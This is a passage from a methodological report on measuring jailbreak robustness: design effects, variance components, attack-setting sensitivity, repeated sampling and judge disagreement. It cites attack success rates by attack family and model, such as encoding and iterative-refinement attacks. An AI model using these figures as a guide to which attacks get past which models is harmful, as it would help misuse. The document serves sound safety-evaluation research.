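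Wording matters for harmful requests too. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one model's compliance with 647 harmful requests ranged from 1.9% to 52.6% depending only on how they were worded.

Even a large wording effect doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every model and every model sees the same words. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used rewordings that were written in advance and sent verbatim to every model. The ranking can still shift if one model is unusually sensitive to a particular wording. Using several wordings of each request averages out some of this interaction between model and wording.

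### Many prompts from few requests

Rewording also makes a test look bigger than it is. A tester can turn 50 requests into 1,000 prompts by writing 20 wordings of each, but a model that is weak on one wording will probably be weak on the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so the number of prompts overstates the information in them.

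The standard correction is the *design effect*, which Kish introduced for survey sampling in 1965. It is the actual variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if the same number of observations were independent. For clusters of equal size,

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per request, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that lies between requests rather than within them. Dividing the number of prompts by DEFF gives the effective sample size. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of DEFF, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

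With 20 wordings per request and ρ = 0.3, DEFF is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 prompts are worth about 149 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is 2.6 times as wide as the naive one. More wordings soon stop helping:

| Wordings of each of 50 requests | Prompts | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 114 | 208 |
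| 20 | 1,000 | 149 | 513 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 840 |

(Illustrative, own calculation.)

The effective number cannot exceed the number of requests divided by ρ, which is 167 in the third column. A correlation near 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured a ρ of 0.258 across 120 prompts with 20 responses each. That gives a design effect of 5.90, which reduces the 2,400 responses to an effective 407.

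A comparison of models needs a ρ calculated from the differences between their verdicts. Suppose Aster and Birch both answer all 20 wordings of an easy request. Their verdicts are highly correlated within that request, but the difference between the models is zero on every wording, so the request adds no error to the gap between them. *Who Gets Named* warns that the ordinary design effect would correct in the wrong direction when the models being compared share prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore calculates ρ from the paired differences.

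In the terms of generalizability theory, that ρ is the model-by-request component divided by the sum of that component and everything that varies between wordings of one request:

ρ = σ²(mr) / (σ²(mr) + σ²(within))

Substituting this into the design effect gives the relative error variance from the previous section, with σ²(mr) divided by the number of requests and the remaining variance divided by the number of prompts (own derivation). The two methods are therefore the same calculation in different notation.

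Even a tiny correlation within clusters can matter when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics* treated the 14 subjects of a general-knowledge benchmark as clusters, with about 859 questions in each, and compared nine pairs of closely ranked models. The median correlation (ρ) was 0.001 and the highest was 0.036. These values imply design effects of about 1.9 and 32 (own calculation).

Prompts that share an attack also form clusters. The benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues has 400 prompts per model, 50 for each of eight attacks. Using the model-by-attack component calculated earlier, ρ within an attack is about 0.18 and the design effect is about 10, so for a claim about attacks in general, the 400 prompts are equivalent to roughly 40 independent ones (own calculation). The MLCommons benchmark combines 264 requests with 11 attacks, for 2,904 prompts per model, but has only 24 requests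 for each hazard. Maple, Yucel and colleagues cite this small sample as one reason for not publishing each model's results by hazard.

A tester who has already collected the data doesn't need to assume a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for any correlation within clusters by summing the products of deviations in each one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that these standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. This is a serious problem when clustering by attack, with only eight attacks, but a minor one when clustering by request, with 264 requests.

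### How one attack can separate two similar models

The effect of an attack can differ between models far more than the effect of a wording does. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven small open-weight models on 520 harmful requests, switching parts of the prompt on and off. Without an attack, the success rate was 20% for a version of Zephyr and 22.88% for a version of Mistral. With an encoding attack, Zephyr's rate fell to 11.73% and Mistral's rose to 85.19%, widening the gap from 3 points to 73. The attack also reversed the order of Zephyr and Llama 2, as Llama 2's rate was lower than Zephyr's without the attack but higher with it, at 24.23%.

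Some of this interaction may have little to do with safety. Maple, Yucel and colleagues note that a model that cannot interpret a transformed prompt will respond harmlessly with or without refusal training. A more capable successor could then look less safe under encoding attacks simply because it can decode the prompts.

### Settings within a single attack

Most attacks have settings, such as a template or a number of rounds, and many papers report only one combination or the best of several. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a position paper from May 2026, propose publishing two more numbers:

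Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union Coverage = share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds

VSM is 0 when all settings work equally well and approaches 1 when only a few of them work. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested an iterative-refinement attack with nine settings (three templates at three search depths) and an encoding attack with 36 settings. They used the same 100 HarmBench requests throughout and judged the results with HarmBench's classifier.

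| Attack class | Model | Best rate | Mean rate | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Iterative refinement | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The models' order depends on the attack. Mistral-7B looks safer than Qwen3-0.6B under refinement and less safe under encoding. This holds whether the tester ranks by best rate, mean rate or Union Coverage, even though the best rate for the encoding attack on Mistral-7B is about five times the mean. Mistral-7B has the lower rate under all nine refinement settings, so trying more settings of that attack would probably not have revealed the reversal.

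The encoding attack is much less consistent. At one value of one setting, the average success rate was 5.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.0% on Qwen3-0.6B. At another value, the averages were 10.3% and 39.5%. At the other four values tested, the attack never worked on either model. If the 36 combinations of settings are treated as a random sample, the variance from the interaction between model and combination is about three times the variance between models. The generalizability coefficient is then about 0.25 for a single randomly chosen combination and about 0.92 for the average over all 36 (own calculations from the published rates, with only three models).

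VSM depends on which settings a tester includes. If the study had kept only the six combinations at the encoding attack's most effective value, VSM for Mistral-7B would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80 (own calculation). VSM values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers cover similar ranges of settings, and a paper that reports a mean rate needs to state how much weight it gives each setting.

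Union Coverage is less sensitive to useless settings, since those same six combinations already cover 95% of the requests. But it rises with every added setting, much as an any-of-K rate rises with K. Part of the increase may come from extra tries rather than differences between settings. If each try had a 5% chance of success, at least one of 36 tries on a request would succeed 84% of the time, even if all the settings were interchangeable (illustrative, own calculation). Maple, Kumar and Tapwal report no repeated runs of a single setting, which would separate these two effects.

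They argue that the best rate understates what an attacker can achieve, because it describes only the strongest single setting, and an attacker can switch settings to reach requests that the strongest one misses. For the five combinations in the table, Union Coverage exceeds the best rate by 18 to 33 points. Their evidence comes from two attacks on small open-weight models, so the size of the gap on leading commercial models is unknown.

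### What a changed budget did to two attacks

An attack's budget is also a setting, and Nguyen and colleagues changed it for two attacks on Vicuna. In their main benchmark, the rewriting attack used five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the fictional-scenario attack used one response per request. According to the SR-Q judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenario on 32%. In the follow-up, rewriting got a single search of up to five rounds, and the fictional scenario got five responses. Rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%, which reversed their ranking.

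The experiment cannot show how much of rewriting's fall came from having fewer responses, because the follow-up also cut the number of starting points for rewriting's search. Each revision depends on earlier results, so one long search and five short ones can explore quite different prompts. Nguyen and colleagues say they tested only the combined change. They ran each version once and don't claim that the difference would repeat. Equal limits on responses also didn't equalize the amount of computation, because rewriting makes extra calls to revise and check its prompts.

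The fictional scenario's result is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If each of the 50 requests had a 32% chance of success per response, about 85% of them would have succeeded at least once in five responses (own calculation). The actual figure was 66%, as expected if some requests are far more resistant than others, although chance variation between runs could also contribute.

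This reversal is between attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues did not rerun the other two models. Putting the new rates into the main table would lower Vicuna's average over eight attacks only from 47% to 46%, because the rise in one attack's rate nearly cancels the fall in the other's (own calculation). In a test that used only rewriting, Vicuna's rate would have dropped by 48 points.

### Can attacks be a random sample?

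Testers can treat a set of requests as roughly a random sample, because they can write or collect thousands of them. That assumption is much less reasonable for attacks, because a typical test has around ten, many of them variations on a few ideas, and nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from. The available attacks are also a biased selection, because researchers publish attacks that worked on the models of the time. Maple, Yucel and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because newer models may resist older attacks better and partly because the original studies defined success differently.

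The ranking can also depend on the settings chosen for each attack. For the MLCommons benchmark, the team tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 development requests and three models, then kept the settings with the highest success rates. If the true success rate is 50%, a rate measured on 15 requests has a standard error of about 13 percentage points for each model (own calculation), so luck probably influenced some of the choices. The selected settings may also suit those three models better than others. The team's rule excluded from the ranking any model that had helped to create the attacks, but one of the eight tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate one attack and to choose settings. Maple, Yucel and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may overstate how much attacks weaken Qwen. They calculate that dropping the attack it helped generate would not change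 Qwen's grade.

An evaluator can treat the attacks as fixed and limit the claim to them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate measures a property of a system only relative to a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals and how attempts arise. For example, "Birch resists these eight attacks better than Aster" is a complete claim, but it doesn't extend to new attacks.

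The alternative is to sample attacks from a taxonomy and count the interaction as error. The MLCommons taxonomy sorts single-message attacks by how they get past safeguards, into four families, eight categories and 17 narrower types. The benchmark team implemented at least one attack from each category but later dropped one category from the results because of a problem with the judge. If a tester covers every category, differences between categories become part of what the test measures, and only the variation between attacks within a category is error. Estimating that variation requires at least two attacks per category. With 11 attacks across the seven remaining categories, at most four categories can have two or more.

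The ranking can depend on how much each attack category counts, which a taxonomy doesn't specify. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), one of seven attack families, impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounted for 51% of the conversations. Suppose attacks from that family succeed 12% of the time on Aster and 6% on Birch, and attacks from every other family succeed 4% of the time on Aster and 7% on Birch. Aster looks safer when all seven families count equally, because its overall success rate is 5.1% and Birch's is 6.9%. Counting the common family as 51% of the total changes the rates to 8.1% for Aster and 6.5% for Birch, which reverses the ranking (illustrative, own calculation). Weighting by use makes sense for estimating everyday misuse, but a tester worried about skilled attackers might prefer the any-attack rate, which needs no weights.

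### Attacks that adapt to each model

Because an adaptive attack writes its own prompts for each target, the prompts are nested within the models even when the requests are crossed with them. With n shared prompts, the error variance of the gap between two models is 2σ²(mp)/n, where σ²(mp) is the model-by-prompt component. With n separate prompts for each model, it becomes

2(σ²(p) + σ²(mp)) / n

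The additional term, σ²(p), is the variance in prompt difficulty, which no longer cancels. It can be large. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to attack results and estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.43 between participants. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on a prompt of average difficulty, it has about a 43% chance on a prompt one standard deviation easier (own calculation).

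The effect of search luck on a ranking depends on how often the attack starts a new search. If it runs a new search for every request, the luck averages out across requests. Suppose the luck of a search has a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 200 requests, it adds about 1 point to the standard error of the gap between two models. If the attack instead searches once for each model and applies the result to all 200 requests, it adds about 14 points, and more requests will not reduce it (illustrative, own calculation). Machado and colleagues used an attack of the second kind, with a sequence of added text for each model. Measuring how much luck affected such a result requires repeating the whole search.

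Some of the difference between the two sets of prompts reflects the models' resistance to attack rather than error. If a search finds effective prompts easily for Aster but only with great effort for Birch, Birch is more resistant, and many testers want to measure that. For them, the search procedure is the test condition, so it should use the same attacker model, budget and stopping rule for every target.

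A tester can restore the crossed design by developing prompts on models outside the ranking and then sending the same prompts to every target, as MLCommons does. But prompts written for one model often work less well on another, so the test may understate what an attacker could do with direct access to the target. Item response theory partly avoids this problem because its estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different items. However, testers must first calibrate each item on many models, and they won't have done that for a prompt that an attack has just generated for one target.

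### Direct estimates are rare

Published jailbreak studies almost never report model-by-request or model-by-attack variance components, which measure how much the differences between models vary across requests or attacks. A tester would need these to choose a sample size. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* includes a random effect for each prompt but none for each combination of prompt and model, so it estimates how much prompts vary in difficulty but not how much that variation depends on the model. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which used 363 prompts and 18 raters, has the same limitation. It tests whether the differences between models change with language and prompt form, but only as fixed effects, which yield no variance component.

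Most studies that use generalizability theory have asked other questions. Anand notes that earlier applications to language models took the test item as the object of measurement, so their results describe the quality of the labels, not the ranking of models. Gringras did analyze the ranking of models, but his benchmarks included no jailbreaks. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for most of the variance in his analysis. Maple, Yucel and colleagues describe the MLCommons benchmark as a design study in the sense of generalizability theory, a first run meant to show how much variance each part contributes, but they don't publish the variance components. They also withhold each model's results by attack category, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't calculate the components.

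The available figures for attacks, such as the 0.032 for Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks, are rough calculations from published tables, and each rests on only two or three small models. No such figures are available for requests, because the tables add up the results over requests. A file with one row for each combination of model, request and attack, identified only by code numbers, would be enough to estimate the components for both attacks and requests without revealing any prompts.

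## How much changes when a prompt is asked again or a model is trained again?

An evaluation needs several responses to the same prompt to distinguish a model's weakness on that prompt from chance. Training also involves chance, so repeating a training run on the same data produces a different model, which may be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. This variation counts as error if the ranking compares the methods that produced the models, but not if it compares particular released models.

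### Asking the same prompt again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choice is. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got responses in more than one of these categories.

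Most benchmarks would show less instability than this, because they use one temperature and two possible verdicts. When responses at each temperature were compared separately, the average share of requests with mixed verdicts was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across all 20 responses, the average share fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as full ones, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. Some of the instability also came from the judge, which sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text.

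Temperature 0 doesn't make a model's responses fully repeatable. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical across repeated runs at temperature 0. Computers process prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. That can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the response then diverges. Verdicts changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, but the changes in each direction nearly canceled, and the study's main measure of harm moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. A shift of 0.06 could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

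### What "95% reliability" means

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for "95% reliability", a figure that comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone. Larsen treated the most common verdict among a prompt's 20 responses as the correct label, then drew smaller samples from the same 20 and checked how often their most common verdict matched it. A single response matched for 92.5% of prompts, three responses for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%.

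The 95% is therefore the share of prompts that get the same label as they would from 20 responses. It is neither a confidence level for the model's success rate nor the probability that two models are in the right order. This share also depends on temperature. When Larsen compared labels with the majority of five responses at the same temperature, one response matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, while three responses matched for only 94.8% at temperature 1.

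Taking the majority verdict can also make a success rate less accurate. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each request. Testing one response per request gives the correct expected success rate of 40%. Taking the majority of three responses gives 35%, and the majority of 21 gives 17% (illustrative, own calculation), because a majority vote ignores harmful responses that are outvoted. A tester who wants the one-response rate should average the verdicts on all the responses.

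### More responses or more requests?

For a test with n requests and K responses from each model to each request, the variance of the measured gap between two models is

Var(gap) = (V_requests + V_responses / K) / n

V_requests is how much the true gap varies from one request to another. V_responses is the chance variation in a single pair of responses, one from each model. Adding requests reduces both terms, but adding responses to the same requests reduces only the second. A test with 1,000 requests therefore averages out much of the chance variation in responses, even if each model answers each request only once.

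Aster and Birch from the first section show the difference. Aster is weak on a tenth of the requests, while Birch resists all of them equally well. The true gap between the two is 3 percentage points.

| Requests | Responses to each request | Responses per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.3 points |
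| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

(Illustrative, own calculation.)

For the same number of responses, new requests are always at least as good as repeats. Repeats help more when two models have similar weaknesses, because the true gap between them then varies little from request to request and most of the error comes from chance variation between responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests of mathematics, programming and other skills, and found that responses to the same question usually varied more than results did between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many responses cut the typical standard error of the gap between two models from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

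Wang did not study jailbreaks, and Aster and Birch differ in their weaknesses more than two versions of the same model probably would. A tester who is comparing two such versions and has no more good requests to add may therefore gain a lot from repeated responses. If the tester has a large supply of requests, getting one response to each is a better use of the budget for measuring a one-response rate.

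### Why repeats matter for an any-of-K rate

An any-of-K rate depends on both the average chance of success and how that chance is spread across requests, as the reversal of Aster and Birch showed. This explains why, in the sampling experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature while the one-response rate stayed near 0.2 in most settings. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, but for more requests it rose from practically zero to a small value. These changes roughly canceled in the average, but even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

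*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that temperature had little effect on the average failure rate. With 100 responses to each prompt, the rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

Repeating plain requests can produce a high any-of-K rate without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, 31% of plain requests succeeded on this model with a single response each, and the best attack reached 88% with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Even so, a high any-of-50 rate is poor evidence that an attack works unless the tester also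 reports the rate for 50 tries without the attack.

In a similar experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. In their main benchmark, which used one response per request, all three judges had counted zero successes on these requests. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the fine-tuned classifier and 50% under SR-Q. It was about 42% in an informal manual review.

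Some high-scoring responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repeating a prompt gives the model more chances to answer, but also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then in 63% of batches of 100 harmless responses it will flag at least one (own calculation).

Sampling many more responses to each prompt can change how models rank. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 plain requests from five models.

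| Model | Requests answered, one response at temperature 0 | Requests answered at least once in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are tied in the one-response column. With more responses, Llama at first complied with fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 responses per request it complied with more.

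### Estimating the any-of-K rate from fewer responses

Few testers can afford 10,000 responses per request. If a tester has n responses to a request and c of them are harmful, the chance that a random K of them include at least one harmful response is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Averaging this over requests gives an unbiased estimate of the any-of-K rate, but only for K up to n.

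Estimating the risk over more than n tries requires an assumption about requests that have not yet produced a harmful response. The simplest method treats each request's observed share of harmful responses as its true chance of producing one, which makes the estimate too low. A request with a 0.1% chance per try has a 90% chance of producing no harmful responses in 100 tries, so the method would usually set its chance to zero. Yet the same request has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 1,000 tries (own calculation).

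The method that Feng and colleagues propose, called SABER, assumes instead that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. SABER estimates both parameters from the number of successes on each request, allowing for the luck in those counts. If R_n is the any-of-n rate already measured, the rate for a larger K is approximately

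R_K ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n) × (n / K)^α

Suppose 77% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.33. The other 23% are still unbroken, and ten times as many tries multiply that share by 10^−0.33, or 0.47. That leaves about 11% unbroken, so an estimated 89% of requests break within 1,000 tries. These figures approximate Feng and colleagues' test of a random-perturbation attack on GPT-4.1-mini (own reconstruction from the published results). The actual rate in that test was 92.6%, and the simple method gave 77%.

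Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's estimates from 100 tries were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12.0 for the simple method. SABER's largest error, about 6 points, was enough to make a ranking misleading. Under one of the two judges, the random-perturbation attack had nearly equal any-of-1,000 rates on GPT-4.1-mini (88.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (88.0%). SABER's estimates were 82.5% and 88.9%, which made GPT-4.1-mini look clearly more resistant.

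The Beta assumption matters most for requests that the model rarely or never answers, and it is hardest to check for those requests. It implies that the model will eventually answer every request, given enough tries. With only 100 tries, a tester can't distinguish a request that the model will never answer from one that it answers once in a million times. SABER also assumes that tries are independent, and its parameters apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced the data. The estimate's average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.9 points with 40.

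A tester with access to a model's weights can also use importance sampling. Angell and colleagues draw responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each response by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate chances of a harmful answer of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. Outside testers usually can't use it on commercial models because the weights are private.

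### Running an attack again

Luck also affects which prompts an attack keeps. A search often stops at the first success, so some of the prompts it keeps succeeded by chance. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of a prompt that succeeded during the search but worked on only five of ten further attempts.

They also repeated whole attacks with five random *seeds*, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rate varied by no more than 20 percentage points between seeds, but for one it varied by 50. The test had only ten prompts, so a 20-point difference is two verdicts. Ten prompts are too few to estimate how much of the variance comes from luck in the attack's search, although the attacks ranked in the same order with every seed.

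### Training the same model again

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict text from a very large collection of data, then *post-train* it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how much each stage affects which jailbreaks work in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 public models with one billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 mixtures of data ("data recipes") with three runs per recipe. They gave each model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

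Every model generated 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models were weak on the same prompts. They also compared 91 attack templates, which are fixed texts that can be wrapped around different requests.

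| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Same template works best | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs | 2.2% of the time |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs | 25.3% of the time |
| Neither | 0.779 | Not given | 26.6% of the time |

Repeating the post-training hardly changed which prompts worked, but repeating the pretraining on the same data changed which ones worked almost as much as switching to different data did. The figures for the best template also include sampling noise, since each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, but that noise affects both kinds of pair.

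Using the same seed did not reproduce a model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. The three models had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.844. Small differences in how the processors did the arithmetic apparently produced substantially different models.

Much of the difference between pretraining runs is in how the models respond to particular combinations of template and request. When the researchers removed each model's average response to every template and every request, the difference in correlation between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.210 to 0.525. In generalizability theory, this is mostly a three-way interaction between model, request and attack, whose effect shrinks as a test covers more combinations. A tester who tries one template on a few requests may learn more about the quirks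 of one training run than about the model's general resistance.

### When a training run counts as error

These correlations describe which prompts work, not how often jailbreaks succeed against a model overall. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance between models in that overall rate to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training run.

A tester ranking released models can ignore this split. Each released model is a *checkpoint*, a fixed set of weights. Users will interact with that checkpoint, not another the developer might have trained, so the effects of its training run are part of what the test measures. Franco's ranking of three Anthropic models, for example, needs no facet for training runs if the only claim is that one of those models gave in more often than another.

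A claim that one training method produces safer models than another is different, because the method could have produced other checkpoints. The method is then the object of measurement, and training runs are a random facet nested within it. With b pretraining runs per data recipe and p post-training runs of each, the split above gives

Generalizability coefficient = 49 / (49 + 32/b + 19/(bp))

| Pretraining runs per recipe | Post-training runs of each | Models per recipe | Coefficient |
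|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

(Own calculation, for the prompts used in the study.)

Repeating only post-training helps little, because the models still share the same random variation from pretraining. The coefficients are rough, since the 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked directly. In 23.4% of comparisons between two data recipes, using one model from each reversed the order found with all six models per recipe. Estimating a recipe's average rate from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points.

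Later training can also shift the overall rate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions with no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every setting, by amounts that depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of requests answered ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.984 after repeated post-training, because a correlation doesn't change if one model is a few points weaker on every prompt.

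Seeds matter less when a method has a large effect. *DACE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with its proposed safety-training method and compared the results with three runs of an older method. The main safety gains were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds. The methods also differed slightly in how well their models followed instructions and answered harmless requests, but the paper treated those differences as noise.

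Many studies lack the resources for this check. *SHARD* (2026), which presents another safety-training method, instead drew five responses per prompt from its already-trained models. The paper notes that this measures variation between responses and cannot replace retraining.

### Evidence from small models

The evidence on pretraining comes from models with at most one billion parameters, all from the same public collection. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when they used different safety data. Their models were also easy to jailbreak. The average non-refusal rate was 53% according to the automatic judge and 28% after an audit of its labels, still far above the rates in Franco's tests of commercial models. Human labels for four of them confirmed that a shared pretraining run made models' weaknesses more alike, although the size of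 the effect was uncertain.

Larger models with more extensive safety training could vary more or less between runs. Testing this would take a lot of computing time. In an earlier study that Chang and colleagues cite, each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours, and comparing methods requires several runs per method.

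## How much do judges disagree, and about what?

A tester who saves every response can have a second judge grade the same text. The target models don't run again, so any change in the success rates comes from the judging. Suppose the first judge graded 200 responses each from Aster and Birch and found success rates of 6% and 3%, and a second judge then regrades them all. The two judges' verdicts can differ in three ways, and a single judge can also give different verdicts when it grades the same response twice.

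| Kind of disagreement | Example | Component | Can it reorder models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | The second judge flags 3 points more of both models' responses | σ²(j) | No, if every model has the same judges |
| Particular responses | The judges flag equally many responses, but not the same ones | σ²(rj) and σ²(mrj) | Yes, by chance, but less as the tester adds requests |
| Particular models | The second judge flags 4 points more of Birch's responses and no more of Aster's | σ²(mj) | Yes, and more requests do not help |
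| Repeated verdicts | The same judge changes its verdict on the same response | Part of the residual | Yes, by chance, but less with more requests or repeats |

(Illustrative. Attacks are left out to keep the components simple.)

For particular responses, only σ²(mrj) affects the order, because σ²(rj) is the same for every model.

A stricter judge rarely shifts every model's score by the same amount. Its verdicts change mainly on borderline responses, so it penalizes models that give many of them more heavily. In Franco's data, for example, the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on how many "harmful" votes the rule required. Only the average change across models cancels out when they are compared, and the differences from that average count as model-by-judge interaction.

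### Asking the same judge again

Language-model judges have a temperature setting, as target models do. Monteuuis and colleagues varied it for the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, in tests on five open-weight target models. At a judge temperature of 0, the success rate was the same whether success required one harmful verdict or ten in a row. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 15 to 54 percentage points lower than at 0. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for a multi-turn attack under the ten-verdict rule.

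The drop of 12 to 24 points in success rate between one verdict and ten, mentioned in the first section, was measured with the judge at temperature 0.5. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates success rates, but that depends on what the rate is meant to measure. If p is the chance that the judge calls a given response harmful, one verdict per response estimates the average of p. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row estimates the average of p^10, as derived in the paper's appendix. As the number of required verdicts grows, the rate approaches the share of responses that the judge always calls harmful.

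The paper gives an example of ten responses, of which the judge always flags seven and flags the other three half the time.

| Rule | Expected rate | Typical variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 85% | 8.7 points |
| Average of ten verdicts | 85% | 2.7 points |
| Ten harmful verdicts out of ten | 70% | 0.5 points |

(Own calculation.)

Averaging reduces noise without changing what is measured. The ten-out-of-ten rule, by contrast, gives repeatable results because it counts nearly every borderline response as harmless. That may suit a tester who wants to count only unmistakable successes, but repeated verdicts from one judge can't establish whether the borderline responses are harmful.

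The rule can also change a ranking. Suppose the judge always flags 5% of Aster's responses and never flags the rest. It always flags 2% of Birch's responses, flags another 8% half the time, and never flags the rest. If each response gets one verdict, the expected rates are 5% for Aster and 6% for Birch. If each response gets ten verdicts and counts only when all ten flag it, the expected rates are 5% and about 2% (illustrative, own calculation).

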